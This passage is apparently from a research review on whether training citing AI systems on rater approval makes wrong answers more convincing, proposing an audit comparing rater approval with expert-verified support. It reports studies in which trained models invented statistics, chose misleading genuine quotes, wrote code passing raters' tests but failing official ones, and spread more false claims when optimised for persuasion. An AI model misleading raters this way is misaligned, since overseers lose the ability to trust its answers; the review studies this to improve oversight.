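Newer audits measure other things, so they don't show how far the 51.5% figure has improved. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy on questions about the news. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. A rater who treated citations as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 higher.

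### How often people open the sources

Ordinary users of AI search almost never open the cited pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses records of web browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links to sources, for about 18% of their searches. When an overview appeared, their next step was to click one of its sources in about 1% of visits.

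This understates checking a little, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview. People also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, and those clicks may have served as checks. The rate was 15% when there was no overview. But most searches don't call for much care, and these people weren't judging answers for anyone else.

People who know they are judging accuracy check more, though still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of their answers, without mentioning references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references. The sample is too small for the exact rates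 to mean much, but the students often accepted an answer without looking at any source.

The checking rates in all these studies are below one third, the threshold below which the misleading passage won in the opening-hours example. Moving a mouse to reveal a web address is also a much weaker check than the one in that example. However, the threshold came from invented numbers, and none of the people in these studies were told to judge whether the sources supported the claims. Raters who are told to do this, like those who spent about ten minutes on each WebGPT comparison, probably check more.

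Page layout also affects how much work it takes to look at a source. Google's overviews on phones may hide all the sources until the user taps to see more. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four layouts on 372 people who wrote short essays with a chatbot's help. All four gave the same details about each source, but some kept them in view while others hid them behind a click or a mouse movement. A card that popped up over the citation made it easy to check sources while working. When answers contained many citations, people whose sources stayed in a sidebar beside the text wrote essays that an automated assessment scored higher for critical thinking. Participants had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have looked at sources by choice. It does suggest that developers can make checking easier without changing the evidence.

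### Time, pay and expertise

Liu and colleagues published one of the few figures for how long a thorough check takes. Their annotators needed about four minutes per answer to rate its usefulness, pick out the sentences that needed support and judge every citation. The researchers paid annotators $1 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each one without, aiming for about $15 an hour.

Many current answers have far more to check. In tests on mental-health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted an average of 27.3 citations in ChatGPT's answers, 13.4 in Google's AI Overviews and 9.2 in Perplexity's. Suppose that checking one citation takes a minute and that raters earn $15 an hour. Checking an average ChatGPT answer would then take 27 minutes and cost nearly $7, and checking two for a comparison would take almost an hour. Checking a training set the size of WebGPT's, which has 21,548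 comparisons, would take about 19,600 hours and cost about $290,000. A large developer could afford that, but checking a small sample or none would be much cheaper.

Flat pay rewards speed. An annotator who finished in two minutes instead of four would have earned $30 an hour if nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by giving annotators a qualifying test with individual feedback and having three people judge each of 250 answers. The annotators agreed at least 82% of the time on every kind of judgment. Ding and colleagues paid a flat $2 for a session that took a median of 17 minutes, or about $7 an hour, and offered nothing extra for spotting a bad citation. This may help explain why their participants checked so little, but that is a guess, since neither study varied the pay. Some training experiments limit judges' time per question, which tests the effect of haste more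 directly.

Expertise can make a claim much quicker to check. One search engine answer in the 2023 audit included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The citation was to a NASA page about the first exoplanet whose existence Webb had confirmed. A rater who skimmed the page would see "first exoplanet" and might approve. An astronomer would reject the claim without opening the page, because other telescopes had photographed exoplanets years before Webb's launch.

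General education seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the subject. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants with more education weren't significantly more likely to check citations. Men, liberals and city residents checked more than others, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because the sample was small.

### Claims that stay expensive to check

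It is often quick to confirm that a page contains a quotation, and much slower to find out whether the quotation settles the question. The 2023 audit found weaker support on questions where this second job is hard:

| Type of question | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer found in a paragraph | 65.9% | 81.5% |
| Answer needs information from several table cells | 47.1% | 71.1% |
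| Debate topics | 47.9% | 70.3% |
| Open-ended essay questions | 44.3% | 67.8% |

A table-type question asks how many Grammy awards Beyoncé has won without her former group, Destiny's Child. One page may give her total and another may list the group's awards. Even if both quotations are accurate, the rater still has to work out which awards to subtract. A rater who saw only the total might well approve a wrong answer.

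Disputed questions take longer to check because the rater has to read evidence that the answer doesn't cite. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studies such questions using a collection of web pages that give opposite answers, for example on whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. One page reports a study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among people who consumed more artificial sweeteners. Another quotes industry groups that call the evidence discredited. Whichever page an answer cited, a rater who opened it would find that it contains what the answer says it does.

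Their dataset has about nine extracts per question, averaging 365 words each. Confirming a single quotation might take one minute, but reading all the extracts for one question would take about 14 minutes at 240 words a minute, plus any time spent deciding which to believe.

Claims that something doesn't exist take a similar effort to check, since a quotation can rarely prove them. To confirm that no study has found a certain side effect, the rater would have to repeat the search and be confident that it was thorough.

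People do seem to want citations for some of these difficult claims. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one needed a citation more. People preferred medical sentences to every other category, choosing them over vague ones 76% of the time, and they chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. All 11 models in the study chose numerical sentences less often than people did. The shortfall was 22.6% for Mistral Small but 0.6% for GPT-5.

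Search products don't always supply citations where people want them most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. It found that 327 overviews had no citations, and that these were more common when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. The rest had 8.5 sources on average. People want citations more for some questions than for others, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment, no type of question led to significantly more checking.

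### What convinces a model that acts as rater

A model grader doesn't get bored and can read a long page in seconds, so checking should be easier for it than for a person. But calls to a model can still be expensive, which is partly why Miroyan and colleagues limited their citation analysis to about 800 conversations. Those conversations contained more than 20,000 web pages, or about 26 each, and the researchers had to leave out pages their software couldn't reach. A grader that receives only the snippets the policy cited, like DR Tulu's, avoids these problems but has no access to what the policy left out.

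Models also differ from people in which evidence sways their answers. Wan and colleagues gave a model two passages with opposite answers to a disputed question and told it to answer yes or no using only those passages. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones, in both orders. A passage's *win rate* was the share of trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2.

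The researchers then edited the passages and found that the models relied mainly on how relevant a passage looked. Adding an opening line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or even lowered it, although such features influence people.

If current graders behave the same way, a policy would gain little by choosing passages full of references, real or fake, and more by choosing passages that repeat the question's wording. Requiring exact quotations would stop the policy from adding that wording itself, but it could still pick a page whose heading happens to match the question. Website owners who want more citations could also write their headings to match questions.

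The experiment tested models from 2023 and earlier on answering questions, rather than on judging whether a passage supported someone else's answer. The models were also told to use only the passages, so they couldn't reject a false claim based on what they had learned in training. A newer grader with its own search tool might be harder to mislead, or might have different weaknesses. Error patterns varied so much in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that developers can't assume results for one model apply to another.

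Asking a model what convinces it doesn't seem to help either. When Wan and colleagues had models rate single passages from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, the ratings had little relation to which passages' answers the models adopted. A developer who wants to know what sways a grader would therefore have to edit passages without changing what they prove and see whether the grader's verdict changes.

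## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A policy has many opportunities to exploit raters who seldom open sources, but training won't necessarily teach it to do so. Finding out requires comparing the same model before and after training.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models with seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a policy on a reward that imitates people's judgments.

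Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards in their experiment. The *oracle reward* measures what the developers really want, which here is a correct answer. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time. The *training reward* is an automatic stand-in for that verdict. If a policy fools only the stand-in, people can still see that its answers are bad and reject them. Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on the stand-in would fool people too.

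One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. The policy chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, about 34 on average. (A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output.)

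For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate project, in which people had judged arguments about the same kind of passage. The other came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two answers. For the programming task, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest unit tests. This was a fair imitation of how people check programs, since raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The raters' verdicts correlated more closely with this reward (0.59) than with correctness (0.49).

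For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. At 240 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it in that time. Ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The raters saw answers to 250 questions for each set-up and didn't know which answers came from the trained policy. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

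| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | False approval rate, before and after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval didn't come from better answers. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

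The false approval rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so the policy gave the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed.

Overall approval rose much less than approval of wrong answers. If half of the reading answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in their approval would by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points. The actual increases of 6 and 9 points suggest that raters also approved fewer of the right answers than before.

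Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the policy, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors after the policy was trained.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both the trained and untrained versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more convincing than the untrained policy's, which were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Asked about open-access journals, the trained policy made up precise figures for what open access would add to the British and American economies. A rater agreed with the wrong answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

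The policy also picked real lines that seemed to support its answer. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The untrained and trained policies both gave the wrong answer, an alien race, and chose lines from the story to support it. Raters thought the untrained policy's lines didn't rule out robots, but the trained policy convinced them that it had supplied "the evidence needed".

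The Belphin case is closer to what a system that cites sources can do, because GopherCite's constraint on quotations would have blocked the invented figures but not a misleading choice of genuine lines. Wen and colleagues analysed these arguments through examples, so it is unclear how much of the rise in false approval would have remained if every quotation had been real.

Some of the change looks like ordinary improvement in writing. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so raters could tell that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent. A developer would normally welcome that, but it also removed a useful warning sign from the wrong answers.

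In the programming task, the trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, and they avoided the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official unit tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. Yet it passed every test the rater wrote, while the untrained policy's clearer program often failed the first one.

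Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness to see whether the flawed reward was responsible, and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than with the imitation rewards. On the reading task, this training did not reward good explanations. The policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure.

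### Missing text in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a serious problem with the reading results, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found by inspecting the code. Neither reward model received the passage during training. Each scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

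The policy also saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, because the software cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the questions. Without that information, the policy could do little but guess and then defend its guess. When the critics repeated the training with the original code, the policy chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

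For the general reward, they then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment.

In a further test, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again removed the text that had been missing. Accuracy stayed little better than guessing, but the original pattern of training reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text alone caused that pattern. Either the older model or the original prompts must have contributed too.

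Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately limited the information because people with little time can't check a long document against every answer. They added that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception.

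Wen and colleagues' point about limited time is reasonable, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned that the reward models lacked the passage. The comparison with earlier debate experiments is also weaker than it looks. Judges in Khan and colleagues' project couldn't read the story either, but software marked which quotations were genuine, and Wen and colleagues' reward models had no such help.

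### What is left of the result

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluation with people, so the measured rise in false approval still stands. But it now shows what a policy learns when it usually can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A policy with access to the evidence might learn something different.

The critics' improved run measured how often the policy was right but not how convincing it was when wrong, and both could have increased. If training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and false approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as it did in the original experiment, the number of wrong but approved answers out of 100 would fall from about 24 to 20. If accuracy had stayed at 50%, the same rise in false approval would have increased that number from 23 to 35. A policy can therefore become better at defending its mistakes while raters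 approve fewer mistakes overall, provided it also becomes more accurate.

Rewards for supported answers are commonly computed without access to the whole source, as with GopherCite and DR Tulu. It is less common for the policy to lack the source, because citing systems usually search before they answer. But some searches find nothing that settles the question, which leaves the policy in much the same position as the one in the reading experiment. The experiment's result is most relevant to those questions.

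Wen and colleagues' control gives this reading some further support. If the control used the same shortened passages, the policy had at least some room to improve, and it did improve when the reward depended on correctness. The text missing from the policy's input would then only partly explain the flat accuracy.

The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues list these as possible causes but say they would be somewhat surprised if these factors explained most of the effect. The training reward also contained real information about correctness, since a program had to pass two genuine tests. The programming task is therefore the clearer example of a policy learning to pass a rater's partial checks without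 fully solving the task, though it involves no quoted evidence.

The critics accept the general argument that optimizing for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly the incentive affects ordinary training.

### Rewarding persuasion outright

Other experiments reward a model for changing people's minds, regardless of whether its answers are supported. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. Across three studies with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models tried to persuade people of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

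One method closely resembles best-of-n. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a second model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points for two open Llama models. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, went from a shift of about six points to nine, level with a much larger GPT-4o model.

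Selecting among replies helped less with models that their developers had already trained heavily, adding about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models give more uniform replies, leaving less to choose between. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied many apparent facts. Models prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, using models and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that made models more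 persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

Making more claims may contribute to persuasion, but it doesn't fully explain it. Across the eight prompting strategies, the number of claims correlated with the shift in opinion at 0.76, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. In the open models, selecting replies by predicted effect added only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At the estimated 0.3 points per claim, that would account for 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so the selected replies must have differed in other ways too.

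Tailoring arguments to the individual, by giving models information about a person's views or training them on such information, added only 0.43 points on average. In political conversation, at least, knowing what persuades people in general mattered much more than knowing the particular person. These models are no longer current, and persuasive ability has since improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of people that included four world-champion debaters.

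El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used an audience's choices as the training signal, which is closer to approval. Two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each read two messages without the source and said which they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, then compared new messages with their sources and flagged false claims.

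| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The figures are for training that included the comments. El and Zou's headline result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. For Llama, disinformation on social media fell.

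The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, election disinformation didn't rise on average, though misrepresentation in sales still did. So in these tests, winning over an audience that can't see the source often, but not always, led to more false claims. The gain in appeal carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

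These experiments show the effect of selecting for persuasion, and both differ from ordinary approval training in ways that probably enlarge that effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had to defend an assigned position, whatever the evidence for it. El and Zou's audience chose the product it would rather buy or the candidate it preferred, and nobody asked whether the claims had support. A rater following GopherCite's instructions would have rejected an answer whose evidence didn't support it. El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

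Rewarding approval is very different from rewarding persuasion if raters check answers well, but the difference shrinks as they check less. If they hardly check, the only difference left is that an answer has to look supported as well as appealing.

### Audits of research assistants

If approval training has these effects in practice, signs of them might appear in the systems people use. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited AI search engines and deep research agents, including versions built on GPT-5. Their software split each answer into statements, downloaded the sources the system listed, and used a model to judge whether each source supported each statement.

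An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided if it didn't contain at least one statement for and one against. A single sentence about the other side was enough to avoid this label. Even so, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from You.com's and 94.8% from Copilot's. The deep research modes' answers were less overconfident than those from the ordinary search modes, though.

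No listed source supported 74.6% of the statements from You.com's deep research mode or 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. Across systems, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Some systems also listed many links that the answer never cited, which can make an answer look better researched than it is. The citation counts that users reward may therefore include pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

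The figure for Perplexity may be unreliable. If only 2.5% of its statements had support, its citations could be 40% accurate only if a large share of them were attached to those few statements. It seems at least as likely that its sources weren't read or judged correctly. The researchers couldn't open about 15% of all the web addresses and left those pages out, so a statement that relied on one of them could look unsupported. The model's judgments of support also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 examples).

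Even a perfect audit of this kind couldn't show that approval training was to blame, because it examines a finished product, and the reward is only one of many things that shaped it. The search engine may return pages on only one side, or the model may have picked up a tendency to agree with users from its original training text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' debate questions were leading, so a system that copied their wording into its searches could easily have found one-sided sources. The companies also don't publish enough about their training to rule these explanations out.

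The audit doesn't measure rater approval either. Raters might have noticed that an answer was one-sided and marked it down, in which case the fault would have survived training despite their low ratings. Showing that approval caused the fault would require another before-and-after comparison, one that includes raters' verdicts and keeps the questions and search results fixed.

### Which versions of the argument the results bear on

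These studies provide little evidence about the most modest version of the argument, in which the policy gives right answers but attaches worse passages than it could have. Wen and colleagues looked for wrong answers that raters approved. A statement that an audit finds unsupported may still be true, but the audit can't show whether training replaced a better citation.

The evidence on wrong answers is stronger, but it doesn't quite show that the policy picks wrong answers because they are easy to defend. In the reading experiment, the wrong answer was fixed and training improved its defence. The persuasion experiments come closer to showing this, because those models could choose what to assert and some asserted more falsehoods. But those experiments rewarded persuasion or popularity, and nobody judged the evidence.

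The programming results fit the claim that training favours outputs that take more work to check. Raters put in slightly more effort and still made more mistakes. The persuasive conversations also fit the claim. Checking 25 claims at a minute each would take 25 minutes, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because nobody designed the training to make checking take more work, and the length limit in the programming task may have contributed.

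A direct test of the argument would train a policy on approval of exact quotations and have experts check the quoted evidence at several points during training, to show whether and when approval diverges from verified support. Each of these projects supplies at most one of those two parts. DeepMind trained GopherCite on approval of exact quotations over several rounds, but its main results for the model are approval rates. Wen and colleagues compared approval with the truth, but their policy wrote free-form arguments and could invent its evidence, and human raters judged its output only before and after training.

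## How to measure the gap between approval and verified support during training

A laboratory that trains a policy on rater approval could measure the gap between approval and verified support alongside its normal work. It would save copies of the policy during training, collect answers from each copy, and have every answer judged both by ordinary raters and by experts with ample time and full access to sources.

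### Two verdicts on every answer

Before training starts, the auditors choose a random sample of the questions people ask the system and keep it out of the training data. Every *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the model, then answers all the questions in the sample. If the finished system uses best-of-n, the audit should include that step, because it also selects for approval. A laboratory that uses only best-of-n has no checkpoints to compare, but it can compare answers at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

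The raters work as they do in training, with the same instructions, screen, pay and time. They aren't told about the audit, because knowing might make them more careful and lead them to approve fewer bad answers. The auditors mix the answers from all checkpoints together and hand them out in random order, so that raters who become stricter over several months don't make the later checkpoints look worse. No rater should see the same question twice. Wen and colleagues followed this rule because people may judge a question better the second time.

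The experts receive the same answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or what the raters thought. Suppose the two groups judge N answers. Raters approve A of them, experts find verified support for V, and B answers pass both tests. Then

approval gap = (A − V) / N

false approval rate = (A − B) / (N − V)

An invented example shows how these can move during training:

| Per 1,000 answers | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
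|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 880 |
| Verified support | 720 | 740 |
| Both | 700 | 730 |
| Approved without verified support | 100 | 150 |
| Verified support but not approved | 20 | 10 |
| Approval gap | 8 points | 14 points |
| False approval rate | 36% | 58% |

Approval rises by eight points and verified support by only two. The later checkpoint is better because more of its answers have verified support, but raters now approve most of the answers that lack it.

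The approval gap alone can miss this kind of problem because it subtracts wrongful rejections from wrongful approvals (100 minus 20 at the earlier checkpoint). If raters approved 700 of 1,000 answers and experts verified 700, but only 500 answers were in both groups, the gap would be zero even though raters had approved 200 of the 300 unsupported answers.

The false approval rate has a different weakness because it doesn't show how many answers are unsupported. Suppose raters approve every supported answer and half of the unsupported ones throughout training, while the number of unsupported answers falls from 400 to 100 per 1,000. The false approval rate stays at 50%, even though the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to five and users are much better off.

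### Keeping the questions equally hard

The auditors should give every checkpoint the same questions, so that an easier batch doesn't look like progress. The web also changes, so all the checkpoints should answer in the same week or from the same stored pages. If a shop posted its new opening hours between two tests, the later checkpoint would have better evidence to choose from.

Even with fixed questions, the false approval rate can rise harmlessly if training fixes unsupported answers that raters already reject. At the earlier checkpoint in the example, raters reject 180 unsupported answers. If training fixed 80 of these and changed nothing else, raters would still approve 100 of the remaining 200 unsupported answers. The false approval rate would rise from 36% to 50%, even though raters approved no additional unsupported answers. In the example, they approve 50 more, so this can't be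 the whole explanation.

An audit can correct for this by counting false approvals only on questions where neither checkpoint's answer has verified support, which is similar to what Wen and colleagues did. There are fewer of these questions, and they are harder than average, so the auditors should report this figure beside the overall rate.

### GopherCite's double evaluation

Raters judged the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions in two separate evaluations. In one, they used the usual app, saw the quotations, and rated 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. In the other, they saw the answers without the quotations and rated 22.2% truthful and informative. They didn't have to do any research for this second evaluation because they were shown the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

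Menick and colleagues report these totals without the overlap between them, but the totals still limit the false approval rate. Of every 100 answers, 77.8 failed the truth test. Even if raters approved every answer that passed, they must also have approved 37.1 that failed, so the false approval rate by this test was at least 37.1 / 77.8, or 48%. It was at most 76%, which is the rate if every approved answer failed the test.

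GopherCite's results do not show that it fooled raters about half the time. The Red Bull answer, "wings", involved at least three problems. The quoted page does contain the claim, as a slogan, so a literal-minded rater could call the answer supported. The system had almost nothing else to quote. The raters apparently knew the claim was false but approved it anyway, against their instructions.

Another answer from the same test shows how much the available sources matter. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%. Raters found the answer supported, and it was also true.

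These problems need different remedies. Clearer instructions might stop raters from approving slogans. When sources are missing, the system needs to be able to decline to answer or, as Menick and colleagues suggest, argue from common sense. Neither remedy would help a rater who believed a misleading quotation.

An audit could separate these cases by asking some raters, after their verdict, whether they believed the answer was literally true. Raters who approve "wings" without believing it are applying the rule too loosely. Raters who believe the false answer they approved are mistaken about the facts, as we would expect if training favours persuasive evidence. The experts could also record whether any available passage would have supported a correct answer.

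DeepMind's second evaluation measured truth rather than verified support, so a true answer with an irrelevant quotation would pass. TruthfulQA's questions are also unusually tricky, so the 37-point difference is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

### Experts can be persuaded too

Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually notice false progress by looking at a few examples themselves. This fails if the examples mislead the developers too. Experts in an audit can also be misled, even though they have more time.

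Suppose that at the later checkpoint, 40 unsupported answers are so convincing that raters approve them and experts mark them as supported. Then only 700 answers are actually supported, not 740, and raters approved 690 of those. The approval gap is 18 points instead of the measured 14, and the false approval rate is 63% instead of 58%. If experts make more of these mistakes as training goes on, the audit will understate the trend it is supposed to detect.

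As a precaution, experts can research each question and write down their own answer before they see the policy's, because an expert who starts with the policy's quotation may look only for pages that agree with it. The experts then open every cited source, read the text around the quotation, and search for what the policy left out, such as a newer page or a failed replication. An expert who only compared the quotation with the answer would approve the old newspaper profile of the pharmacy.

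Two experts can check each answer separately, and a third can look for evidence against the answer whenever they disagree. Some answers will remain undecided. The auditors can calculate the results once counting these as supported and once counting them as unsupported, and report the range.

### Separating reward-model errors from rater errors

Only the reward model's scores affect the policy during training, so the audit should record those too. Suppose raters approve 800 of the earlier checkpoint's 1,000 answers, and the auditors set a cut-off score that 800 answers also exceed. They keep this cut-off for the later checkpoint, where 940 of 1,000 answers exceed it, raters approve 880 and experts verify 740. The share of answers above the cut-off is then six percentage points higher than the share raters approve, which is 14 points higher than the share experts verify.

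Fresh ratings could reduce the six points, but not the 14 points if the raters kept making the same mistakes. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals, as they can in the approval gap, so the auditors also need to look at individual answers.

It helps to have several raters judge each unsupported answer. If only one of three approves it, the approval may be a random slip, but if all three do, they probably share a weakness that training can exploit. The main figures should still use single verdicts unless the laboratory trains on majority votes.

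### How many answers the audit needs

The usual standard for such a test is an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the answers at the two checkpoints are independent, the number needed at each is about

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here d is the change to detect (0.05 for five percentage points), and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of a single answer's result at the two checkpoints. For a rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). For the approval gap, each answer counts as 1 if raters wrongly approve it, −1 if they wrongly reject it, and 0 otherwise. If f is the share of answers they wrongly approve and g is the share they wrongly reject, the variance is f + g − (f − g)².

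| Five-point change | Answers needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Approval rate, from 80% to 85% | 900 |
| Approval gap, from 8 to 13 points | 775 |
| False approval rate, from 36% to 41% | 5,500 |

The second row assumes that wrongful approvals rise from 10% to 14% of answers and wrongful rejections fall from 2% to 1%. The last row needs a much larger sample because the test uses only unsupported answers. It needs about 1,480 of them, and only about 27% of answers in the example are unsupported. A better policy gives fewer unsupported answers, so measuring how convincing they are takes a larger audit. If only 10% of answers were unsupported, the audit would need nearly 15,000 answers per checkpoint.

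If an expert spends half an hour on each answer, checking 775 answers takes about 390 hours and checking 5,500 takes 2,750 hours. Using the same questions at both checkpoints can reduce this time, because a question that leads to a wrongful approval at one checkpoint will often do so at the other. If the correlation between the two results is 0.5, measuring the approval gap requires about 390 questions instead of 775.

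Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting the rise from 36% to 58% in the example takes only about 300 answers per checkpoint. An audit with 115 questions, the number in GopherCite's test on Natural Questions, could reliably detect only changes of about 13 to 16 points from an approval rate of 80%.

The auditors should choose their main comparison in advance, such as the first checkpoint against the last. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and testing them all would produce about two false alarms on average even if nothing had changed.

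### Model judges in place of experts

A laboratory could save most of this expert time by having a model decide whether the citations support the answers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes, has tested how well models do this.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with trained NIST judges on answers from 45 systems. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) Each judge saw a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, and chose full, partial or no support. The table covers 6,742 such pairs that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's labels:

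| NIST judge's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the NIST judges agreed exactly on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o rated 46% of the pairs as fully supported, while the judges rated 41% that way. This five-point difference is as large as the change an audit might be designed to detect.

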